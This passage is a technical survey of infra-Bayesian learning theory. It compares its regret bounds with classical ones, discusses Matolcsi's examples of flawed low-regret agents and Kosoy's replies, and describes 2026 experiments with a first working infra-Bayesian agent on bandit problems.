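With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is about 63√T for λ = 10 and 25√T for λ = 4. Moradipari and colleagues conjecture that √H could replace λ, which would give 20√T, the same as the lower bound for ordinary MDPs. Their figures depend on taking the dimension of the class of environments to be SAH. Each combination of state, action and step has S possible next states, so counting the free probabilities would instead give about S²AH, and the bound for λ = 10 would be about 200√T.

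### Priors that favour some environments

Before she worked on credal sets, Kosoy also proved bounds that depend on the entropy of the prior. Her bound for an agent with an advisor grows as a power of the number of hypotheses. Entropy grows at most with the logarithm of that number, and it is lower if the prior favours a few hypotheses. The entropy is 6.9 nats for 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, but 1.0 if one of them has 90 percent of the weight and the others share the rest equally.

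These bounds apply to deterministic environments and combine the entropy with a *prediction dimension*, which is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which earlier outcomes never determine the next one. For a class of MDPs this is at most SA, but it can be far smaller. Suppose the world is a ring of 100 cells, each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state, its two neighbours and which of two actions the agent takes, and the same unknown rule applies to every cell. If the reward is also an average of local scores, the prediction dimension is at most 2³ × 3 = 24, although the world has 2^100 states.

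One of the entropy bounds, which covers a single unbroken run without traps, has an extra factor that depends on how quickly a state's value changes with the discount factor. No infra-Bayesian bound for MDPs yet uses this kind of structure.

### One distribution per action

The classical theory is the special case in which every credal set has a single member. If M(a) contains only the distribution μ_a, the worst-case expected reward is simply the expected reward under μ_a. Only one environment obeys M, so nature has no choices and maximin regret becomes

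$$T\cdot\max_a \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu_a}[r(a,o)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right].$$

This is ordinary regret, and averaging it over a prior gives Bayesian regret. The long-run theorems about countable classes and prior-optimal policies carry over almost word for word.

The quantities that are new in the infra-Bayesian bounds also add at most a constant factor in this case. For an ordinary linear bandit with D parameters, Kosoy shows that the sine is 1 and the condition number R is at most 2. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound by Appel and Kosoy then becomes D√T, which is the best possible classical rate.

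The classical case doesn't need a separate term for overestimation. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two distributions at Hellinger distance d have expected rewards that differ by at most √2 × d. If the total squared distance over T rounds is at most β, the estimated rewards can therefore exceed the real ones by at most √(2βT) in total. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, β is about 12.2 and this limit is about 494. The pessimistic bettor in RUE gives a limit of 470 for credal sets, so this extra safeguard doesn't worsen the rate.

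### The two theories side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per round, except in the episodic row, where they add up to at most 1 per episode. In the linear row, D is the number of parameters, and the infra-Bayesian bound uses Kosoy's dimensions $D_Z$ and $D_W$.

| Setting | Classical regret | Infra-Bayesian regret | Lower bound | Efficient algorithm known? |
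|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-armed bandits | $\sqrt{nT}$ | $\sqrt{nT}$ | $\sqrt{nT}$ for both | Yes for both |
| Linear bandits | $D\sqrt{T}$ | $D_Z\left(\frac{1}{\text{sine}}+1\right)R\sqrt{D_W T}$ | $D\sqrt{T}$ for both | Yes for both if arms and outcomes fill balls |
| Episodic MDPs | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ for both | Classical: yes, for convenient priors. Robust: only with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ |
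| General classes | $T$ × coefficient, plus the cost of estimation | $2T$ × fuzzy coefficient, plus overestimation | Classical: close to the upper bound. Robust: much looser | Not in general |
| Unbroken runs, visible states | $\sqrt{SAT/(1-\gamma)}$ | Learnable in the limit if communicating, but no known rate | Classical: same order. Robust: none beyond the classical one | Classical: yes. Robust: no |

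The classical entry for episodic MDPs is Moradipari and colleagues' bound with λ = H. The entry for unbroken runs uses Liu and Su's measure of regret, which takes the agent's earlier mistakes as given. The other classical rates hold in the worst case, not just on average over a prior.

The lower bounds for ordinary bandits and MDPs apply to the robust versions because those include the ordinary ones as special cases.

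### Why a larger bound can be worth having

For episodic MDPs, the robust bound is S times the classical one. In the example with 10 states, it is 632√T instead of 63√T, so it becomes informative after 400,000 episodes instead of 4,000. But the robust bound covers many more environments, as the worn pump example shows.

Suppose the pump's probability of wearing out is always 0.1 on a day it runs, and an overhaul always works with probability 0.5. An owner who knew this could expect to earn 2.80 over three days, compared with the 2.62 that the original robust hypothesis guarantees. An ordinary MDP is also a robust MDP, so the class that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns includes this description of the pump. The algorithm will therefore earn nearly 2.80 per episode in the long run, though its bound allows it to take longer than a classical learner.

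Now suppose the probability of wear varies between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the weather and on how the owner has treated the pump. No ordinary MDP with these two states is then correct, so the classical theorem doesn't apply. The robust bound still holds, and guarantees nearly 2.62 per episode. A classical agent could add the weather and the pump's past treatment to the state, but it would have many more states to learn about and would need to know in advance which factors matter.

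A Bayesian bound averages regret over the prior, so it allows high regret in environments with little prior weight, while Appel and Kosoy's bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class. For linear bandits with one distribution per action, the robust bound gives this stronger guarantee and still achieves the classical rate.

Some of the differences do reflect gaps in the infra-Bayesian theory. Its lower bound for general classes doesn't apply when the coefficient shrinks as fast as it does for bandits, but the classical lower bound still applies. The classical theory also covers more kinds of task. For example, Moradipari and colleagues prove bounds for MDPs whose transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action, and for MDPs built from mixtures of known distributions, where the bound depends on the number of component distributions instead of the number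 of states. There is no comparable result for robust MDPs.

### Is there an infra-Bayesian version of posterior sampling?

Posterior sampling did far better than optimistic algorithms on ordinary MDPs in experiments that Moradipari and colleagues cite. A version for credal sets would therefore be attractive, but nobody seems to have published a regret bound for one. IUCB is optimistic, as are Kosoy and Pathak's learners, and E2D chooses its actions by minimising the fuzzy coefficient. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy says she used "imprecise" in her thesis title because her bound is worst-case over the class, and so isn't Bayesian in any non-trivial sense.

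RUE has something similar to a posterior. Its bettors' starting wealth is a kind of prior, and bettors whose hypotheses predict badly lose wealth. An agent could draw a hypothesis with probability proportional to its bettor's wealth and play the best action under that hypothesis. But the classical proof wouldn't apply to this agent, because that proof requires the agent to pull each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is best. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a bettor's share of the wealth isn't the probability that its hypothesis is true.

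The game in which Thompson sampling fails shows that this is more than a technical problem. The agent keeps losing reward without ever seeing the one payoff it is unsure of, the reward for left against top. The classical argument relies on high regret always bringing information, which doesn't happen in this game, so no bound of that form is possible.

An optimistic agent avoids this loss by assuming that the unknown payoff is the higher of the two possible values. It therefore always plays left and earns 0 per round, the value of the game. If the opponent switched to top, the agent would see the payoff at once and could correct a wrong assumption.

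## What do the bounds say about worlds the agent cannot fully describe?

According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, infra-Bayesian theory addresses the problems of agents that don't or can't consider the true environment possible when they start to learn. A regret bound helps such an agent only through the true hypotheses in its class, so its usefulness depends largely on how much those hypotheses rule out. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) tests this with small examples in which agents with excellent regret bounds do plainly stupid things.

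### A flaw that low regret allows

In the first example, action X always earns 1 and action Y always earns 0. After each round the agent also sees a bit that doesn't affect its reward. The agent's hypothesis class contains only classical bandits, in which each action has a fixed probability of producing a 1.

Suppose a policy starts with Y, keeps playing it while the bits run 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X forever once the pattern breaks. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the policy plays Y for two rounds on average, and under every other bandit hypothesis in the class this average is at most about 2.2. The policy's regret on the class therefore stays below 2.2 however long the agent plays, which is far better than √T. But if the bits in the real environment always alternate this way, the agent plays Y forever and its regret is T.

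A policy can also have this flaw when the alternation is imperfect. Suppose the policy plays Y whenever the numbers of 0s and 1s in the first n rounds differ by at most √n and at most √n bits repeat the previous bit. After 10,000 rounds, this allows 100 repeats, whereas a fair coin would produce about 5,000. The policy still has low regret on every bandit hypothesis, but it fails in an environment where the bits mostly alternate.

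Matolcsi concedes that the example feels contrived, since it's hard to see why an agent would have this flaw. But the policy has low regret on the class, so a theorem about all such policies covers it too and can't by itself guarantee sensible behaviour outside the class.

Enlarging the hypothesis class removes the flaw for some sequences but not for others. A hypothesis with two hidden states can describe the alternating sequence exactly, so low regret on all communicating finite-state hypotheses rules out this flaw. The agent could still have a similar flaw on a sequence with a 1 at every *square-free* position and a 0 everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.) The rule is simple, but the sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, and every classical finite-state hypothesis assigns long stretches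 of it a vanishingly small probability.

### Optimal policies and lying messages

A policy that is optimal for a prior, and doesn't merely have low regret, avoids such flaws in one special case. Suppose the agent is certain that its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence some probability. An optimal policy then never plays an action that yields less reward than another whatever the observation, because switching to the better action would always raise its expected reward.

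The argument fails if the agent thinks its actions might affect what it sees. In Matolcsi's next example, a 0 earns 10 and a 1 earns nothing, while playing X adds 1 to the reward and playing Y adds nothing. (Dividing by 11 would put the rewards on the usual scale.) The bits don't in fact depend on the actions, so the agent should always play X. But the bits spell out an offer in Morse code of 1,000 rounds of 0s if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. The 0s don't appear. The bits then spell out an apology and the same offer for round 10,000, and so on.

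Suppose the prior contains a hypothesis for each power of ten, under which the message appears and the promise is true. If every other hypothesis makes such messages very unlikely, the agent will give the latest promise a probability of at least one half. At round t it then gives up 1 for an even chance of 10 at about round 10t. This looks worthwhile as long as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\cdot\gamma^{9t} > 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad t < \frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)}.$$

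The messages therefore fool the agent for about 18 percent of its effective horizon, or nearly 1,800 rounds if the horizon is 10,000. A longer horizon doesn't reduce this share. The class is learnable, and none of its hypotheses contains a trap, since each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds. But the theorem about prior-optimal policies doesn't apply, because the lying environment isn't in the class.

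An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same messages. Suppose its prior favours hypotheses that force nature both to send the message and to keep the promise, and gives little weight to hypotheses that force nature only to send the message. If nature had enough control over the bits to send the message by choice, it could have shown the agent only 1s instead. The agent therefore concludes that nature was forced to send the message, and so must also keep the promise.

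Both versions depend on a strange prior, and a more natural one might avoid the problem. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised Bayesian method that gives some weight to every computable sequence, and more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the other bits follow no computable rule. No hypothesis fits such a sequence, but the method's predictions for the even bits still converge to 0 with certainty.

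This is essentially the example that the 2020 introduction used to motivate infra-Bayesian theory, so a Bayesian doesn't always fail on a partly unpredictable sequence. However, the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. When Matolcsi wrote, it was also unknown whether the method would learn the right probability if each even bit were 0 with 80 percent probability, independently of the other bits. Credal sets make that case easier. The forecaster in Kosoy's 2017 paper is certain to learn this regularity if its class contains the hypothesis that fixes the probability for even bits and leaves the odd bits unconstrained.

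### Where the credal set has to go

Adding credal sets to a classical learner doesn't automatically help it outside its class. In the comments on one of Gelb's posts, Pathak, who later wrote the paper on tractable robust bandits with Kosoy, suggested keeping ordinary environments as the hypotheses and using a credal set C of priors over them. The learner would then try to minimise

$$\max_{\zeta\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\zeta}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta)\big],$$

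where Reg(π, θ) is the ordinary regret of policy π in environment θ.

Kosoy objected that the proposal does nothing about non-realizability, and Pathak agreed that he had lost sight of the original goal. She was right, because accounting for uncertainty about which complete description is correct doesn't help when none of them is. The alternating sequence is an example. The flawed policy's regret is below 2.2 in every classical bandit environment, so its average regret is below 2.2 under every prior, including the worst one in any set. But the policy still plays Y forever when the bits alternate.

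Infra-Bayesian theory instead puts the credal sets inside the hypotheses, so the hypothesis class only needs to contain a non-trivial coarsening of the truth. Kosoy thinks it probably does. But a true, non-trivial hypothesis may still give the agent no protection.

### How much a partial truth protects

The first flaw reappears if an infra-Bayesian agent has only bandit hypotheses. Suppose the rewards are the same as in the Morse code example, and each hypothesis limits the probability of a 1 to a range that is the same for both actions. On the alternating sequence, an agent that always plays X earns an average of 6 per round, while the flawed policy earns 5.

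Nature gains little by exploiting the flaw under any of these hypotheses. If Nature may produce a 1 with probability above 0.6, it can keep even an agent that always plays X below 5 per round, so using the alternating pattern to trigger the flaw would give the agent more than Nature has to. If the limit on that probability is 0.6 or lower, the pattern survives each further pair of rounds with probability at most 0.6, so the agent plays Y for at most about five rounds on average. The flawed policy therefore has low maximin regret on the whole class. If some hypotheses let the actions influence the bits, a low-regret policy would also have to test X occasionally, but it could still return to Y whenever the pattern held.

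Suppose the class contains a better hypothesis for the square-free sequence, namely that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, while nature chooses the others. This hypothesis is true of the sequence but leaves 24 of every 36 bits open, a share of about 0.667. The share of square-free positions is 6/π², or about 0.608.

If the agent always plays X, it earns at least 1 + 10 × 0.333 = 4.33 per round, even if nature puts a 1 in every free position. If the agent responds to the square-free sequence by always playing Y, it earns only 10 × 0.392 = 3.92. To exploit this flaw, nature has to give up 1s in about 5.9 percent of positions. This earns the agent an extra 0.59 per round but loses it the 1 per round it would have earned from X. The flaw therefore causes a regret of about 0.41 per round on this hypothesis, so no policy with low regret on the class can have it.

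As Matolcsi says, this is a real improvement on the classical theory. A hypothesis that leaves most positions unspecified can still protect the agent in an environment that no finite-state hypothesis fully describes. But the protection is partial. A low-regret agent must average at least about 4.33, and on the square-free sequence it earns 3.92 plus the fraction of rounds in which it plays X, so it has to play X in only 41 percent of rounds. The next table gives the same calculation for coarser and finer hypotheses, all of which are true.

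| Positions where the bit must be 0 | Share of free positions | Maximin value | Rounds in which a low-regret agent must play X | Length of the repeating cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 0.750 | 3.50 | None | 4 |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 0.667 | 4.33 | 41% | 36 |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 0.640 | 4.60 | 68% | 900 |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 0.627 | 4.73 | 81% | 44,100 |

The hypothesis in the top row correctly fixes a quarter of all the bits, but the agent can still play Y forever. The sequence is so much better than the hypothesis guarantees that the agent can forgo the full value of X and still exceed the benchmark.

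Better protection requires a much more detailed hypothesis. Each hypothesis must track the position within its cycle, so a simple finite-state version of the bottom row needs 44,100 states. Smaller mistakes are also harder to rule out. If X added 0.2 to the reward instead of 1, the first three hypotheses would give no protection, and the fourth would require X in only about 5 percent of rounds.

According to Matolcsi, the theory's main hope is a class of hypotheses narrow enough for the agent to represent, yet rich enough to approximate every environment it is likely to meet. Nobody has specified such a class, and Matolcsi doubts that theory can say much about which classes are realistic. Kosoy gave several reasons for optimism in the comments. She argued that a version of the Solomonoff prior with limited computing time almost works, and fails only because of limits on efficient computation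 that are widely believed but unproved. She also argued that the success of deep learning suggests simple algorithms can find useful regularities in very different fields, and she expects the mathematical explanation to be a prior that is both rich and tractable. An agent might also represent complicated hypotheses symbolically, without working out everything they imply, as people seem to do.

These are reasons to look for a suitable class, and the results on tractable bandits are a small step toward one. But Kosoy and Pathak's class contains only linear constraints on vectors in balls, which is far from a prior that could handle the square-free sequence.

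### Unexplained good luck

The top row of the table has the same problem as the earlier example, in which an agent can waste its surplus by touching a hot stove. In Matolcsi's version, the agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, but it has no theory of anything else and expects the worst from the rest of the world. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to lure it to the stove and stays away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin are together worth more than an unburned hand, so they can't be a trick. None of the agent's hypotheses explains this good fortune, and its regret bound no longer gives it any reason to avoid the stove.

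A hypothesis about the agent's average luck over its whole life would help, but the ban on mentioning the discount factor excludes it.

Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove to explore. The example is chosen to make this look foolish, but early chemists may also have looked foolish when they played with their chemicals. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already explored and been burned many times. It seems odd that a guarantee about the stove should stop holding because the weather changed.

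Kosoy accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule this out, but thought that natural algorithms would behave better than the bound requires. An optimistic learner such as UCB follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included touching it. It wouldn't burn itself for no reason, but it could do so out of superstition. Suppose one hypothesis is that touching the stove brings good weather. If the weather is good anyway, each burn is followed by sunshine, as the hypothesis predicts. IUCB, which is also optimistic, discards a hypothesis only when the outcomes don't fit it, so it could go on touching the stove forever and still meet its regret bound.

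Kosoy then looked for a stricter standard than low regret. She called a policy *robustly optimal* for a hypothesis if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the hypothesis has a little added noise. The noise forces the policy to behave sensibly even after events that nature would never choose to produce.

In her example, with rewards in place of losses, the agent earns 1 for observation p and nothing for observation q, and action a earns 0.1 more than action b. If the agent's hypothesis allows any observations, the worst case is an endless run of q. Always playing a is optimal, but so is a policy that plays a until it sees p and then switches to b, since p never appears in the worst case. With a little noise, p appears now and then, and the second policy earns 0.1 less whenever it plays b, so only the first policy is robustly optimal.

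The new standard is a problem when several hypotheses are true, as they often are. A broad hypothesis and a more specific one can both be true without sharing an optimal policy, so an agent can't always be robustly optimal for every true hypothesis. Kosoy considered requiring only that the agent's policy be robustly optimal for some more specific version of a true hypothesis. But this would again allow the odd policy, because one more specific version might be that playing b after seeing p leads to more p. She guessed that the standard might work for environments that ignore the agent's actions, if the agent could randomise without nature seeing the result. But the theory might then no longer be able to represent an opponent who predicts the agent.

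She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never rule out a hidden benefit. An agent with a perfect model of its environment wouldn't need to, but it would also never have unexplained good luck. This is a reasonable defence of occasional exploration, but it doesn't limit how often the agent burns its hand. The regret bounds don't limit this either while the agent's good luck lasts.

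### The first working agent

These arguments were only about theoretical agents until 2026, when Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems without states.

Their agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of points, each a probability distribution with the scale and offset described earlier. The list contains only the corners of the full set, which are enough to find the worst case. To choose a policy, the agent calculates the value of each of finitely many candidates under every stored point and picks the one whose lowest value is highest. An observation changes the points but never adds corners, so the list doesn't grow. The agent can combine hypotheses by taking a weighted average, as a Bayesian would, or by pooling them without weights and assuming the worst.

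The agent should be an ordinary Bayesian when it stores only one point. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four two-armed bandits, where its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent with the same prior and random numbers.

They also tested the agent on *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box behind. In their version, the closed box holds $10 or nothing and the open box always holds $1. Taking only the closed box is better than taking both if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent switched from taking both to taking only the closed box at that point. They gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested its decision rule and involved no learning.

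In the earlier *interval bandit* test, the first arm gives a reward with probability 0.3 to 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4 to 0.8. These probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better pulls it forever, and in the worst case loses 0.5 per round compared with the best policy for the true environment. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 per round.

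That is a weak comparison, because a Bayesian who is certain of one environment can't learn anything. Aryal and colleagues argue, correctly, that a Bayesian has to add a prior that the constraints don't supply. But the most obvious choice, a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities, would also favour the second arm, as they point out. Exp3 would have been a stronger comparison. In the long run it would average at least about 0.4 per round however the probabilities changed, and nearly 0.7 if the first arm stayed at its highest reward rate.

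### Catastrophes in safe and risky worlds

In the *trap bandit*, the infra-Bayesian agent does have something to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000 on each pull. (This isn't a trap in the usual sense, because the loss doesn't affect later rewards.)

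The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms but none to whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents have a prior probability for that too. Aryal and colleagues ran one set of tests in which 99 percent of worlds were risky and another in which 1 percent were. They again measured regret against the best policy for the true environment.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
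|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 610 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% risky | 29 | 125 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 595 | 950 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
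| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The figures imply that each run lasts 100 rounds and that each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. That arm then earns 9.6 less reward per pull on average than the other arm, so in the typical risky world the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, the worse arm earns 0.4 less per pull. There, the infra-Bayesian agent worked out which arm gave rewards more often and avoided it, typically pulling the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

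The infra-Bayesian agent therefore did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. It did no better than one with the right prior, and about 100 times worse when most worlds were safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's caution caused this last result.

The advantage appears only when the prior is quite wrong. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm gives a reward more often, it expects 0.7 − 10q from that arm, where q is its probability that the world is risky, and 0.3 from the safer arm. It therefore prefers the safer arm whenever q is above 4 percent. A Bayesian who thought the two kinds of world equally likely would also have been cautious. The experiment included priors of 1 percent and 99 percent but none in between.

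The results also depend on the length of the runs. A single catastrophe proves that the world is risky, so an overconfident Bayesian agent pulls the dangerous arm about 100 times on average before stopping for good. Its expected regret in a risky world never rises much above 960, however long the run. In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent never tests the better arm enough to stop suspecting it, so its regret grows by 0.4 per round without limit. After about 2,400 rounds that regret exceeds 960, and the overconfident Bayesian then has the lower worst-case regret. After 10,000 rounds the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is about 4,000.

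By the maximin standard, the infra-Bayesian agent has almost no regret in the safe world, because its one broad hypothesis allows the world to be risky and so guarantees only 0.3 per round. The agent is cautious because this hypothesis pools the safe and risky possibilities. If the class also contained "the world is safe" as a separate hypothesis, low regret on the class would require a learner such as E2D to try the better arm, as the overconfident Bayesian does.

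The experiments test the maximin decision rule and the method of updating beliefs, but not the √T theorems. Aryal and colleagues say their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The agent handles only small sets of hypotheses with finitely many outcomes, and they were still extending it to tasks with several steps when they wrote.
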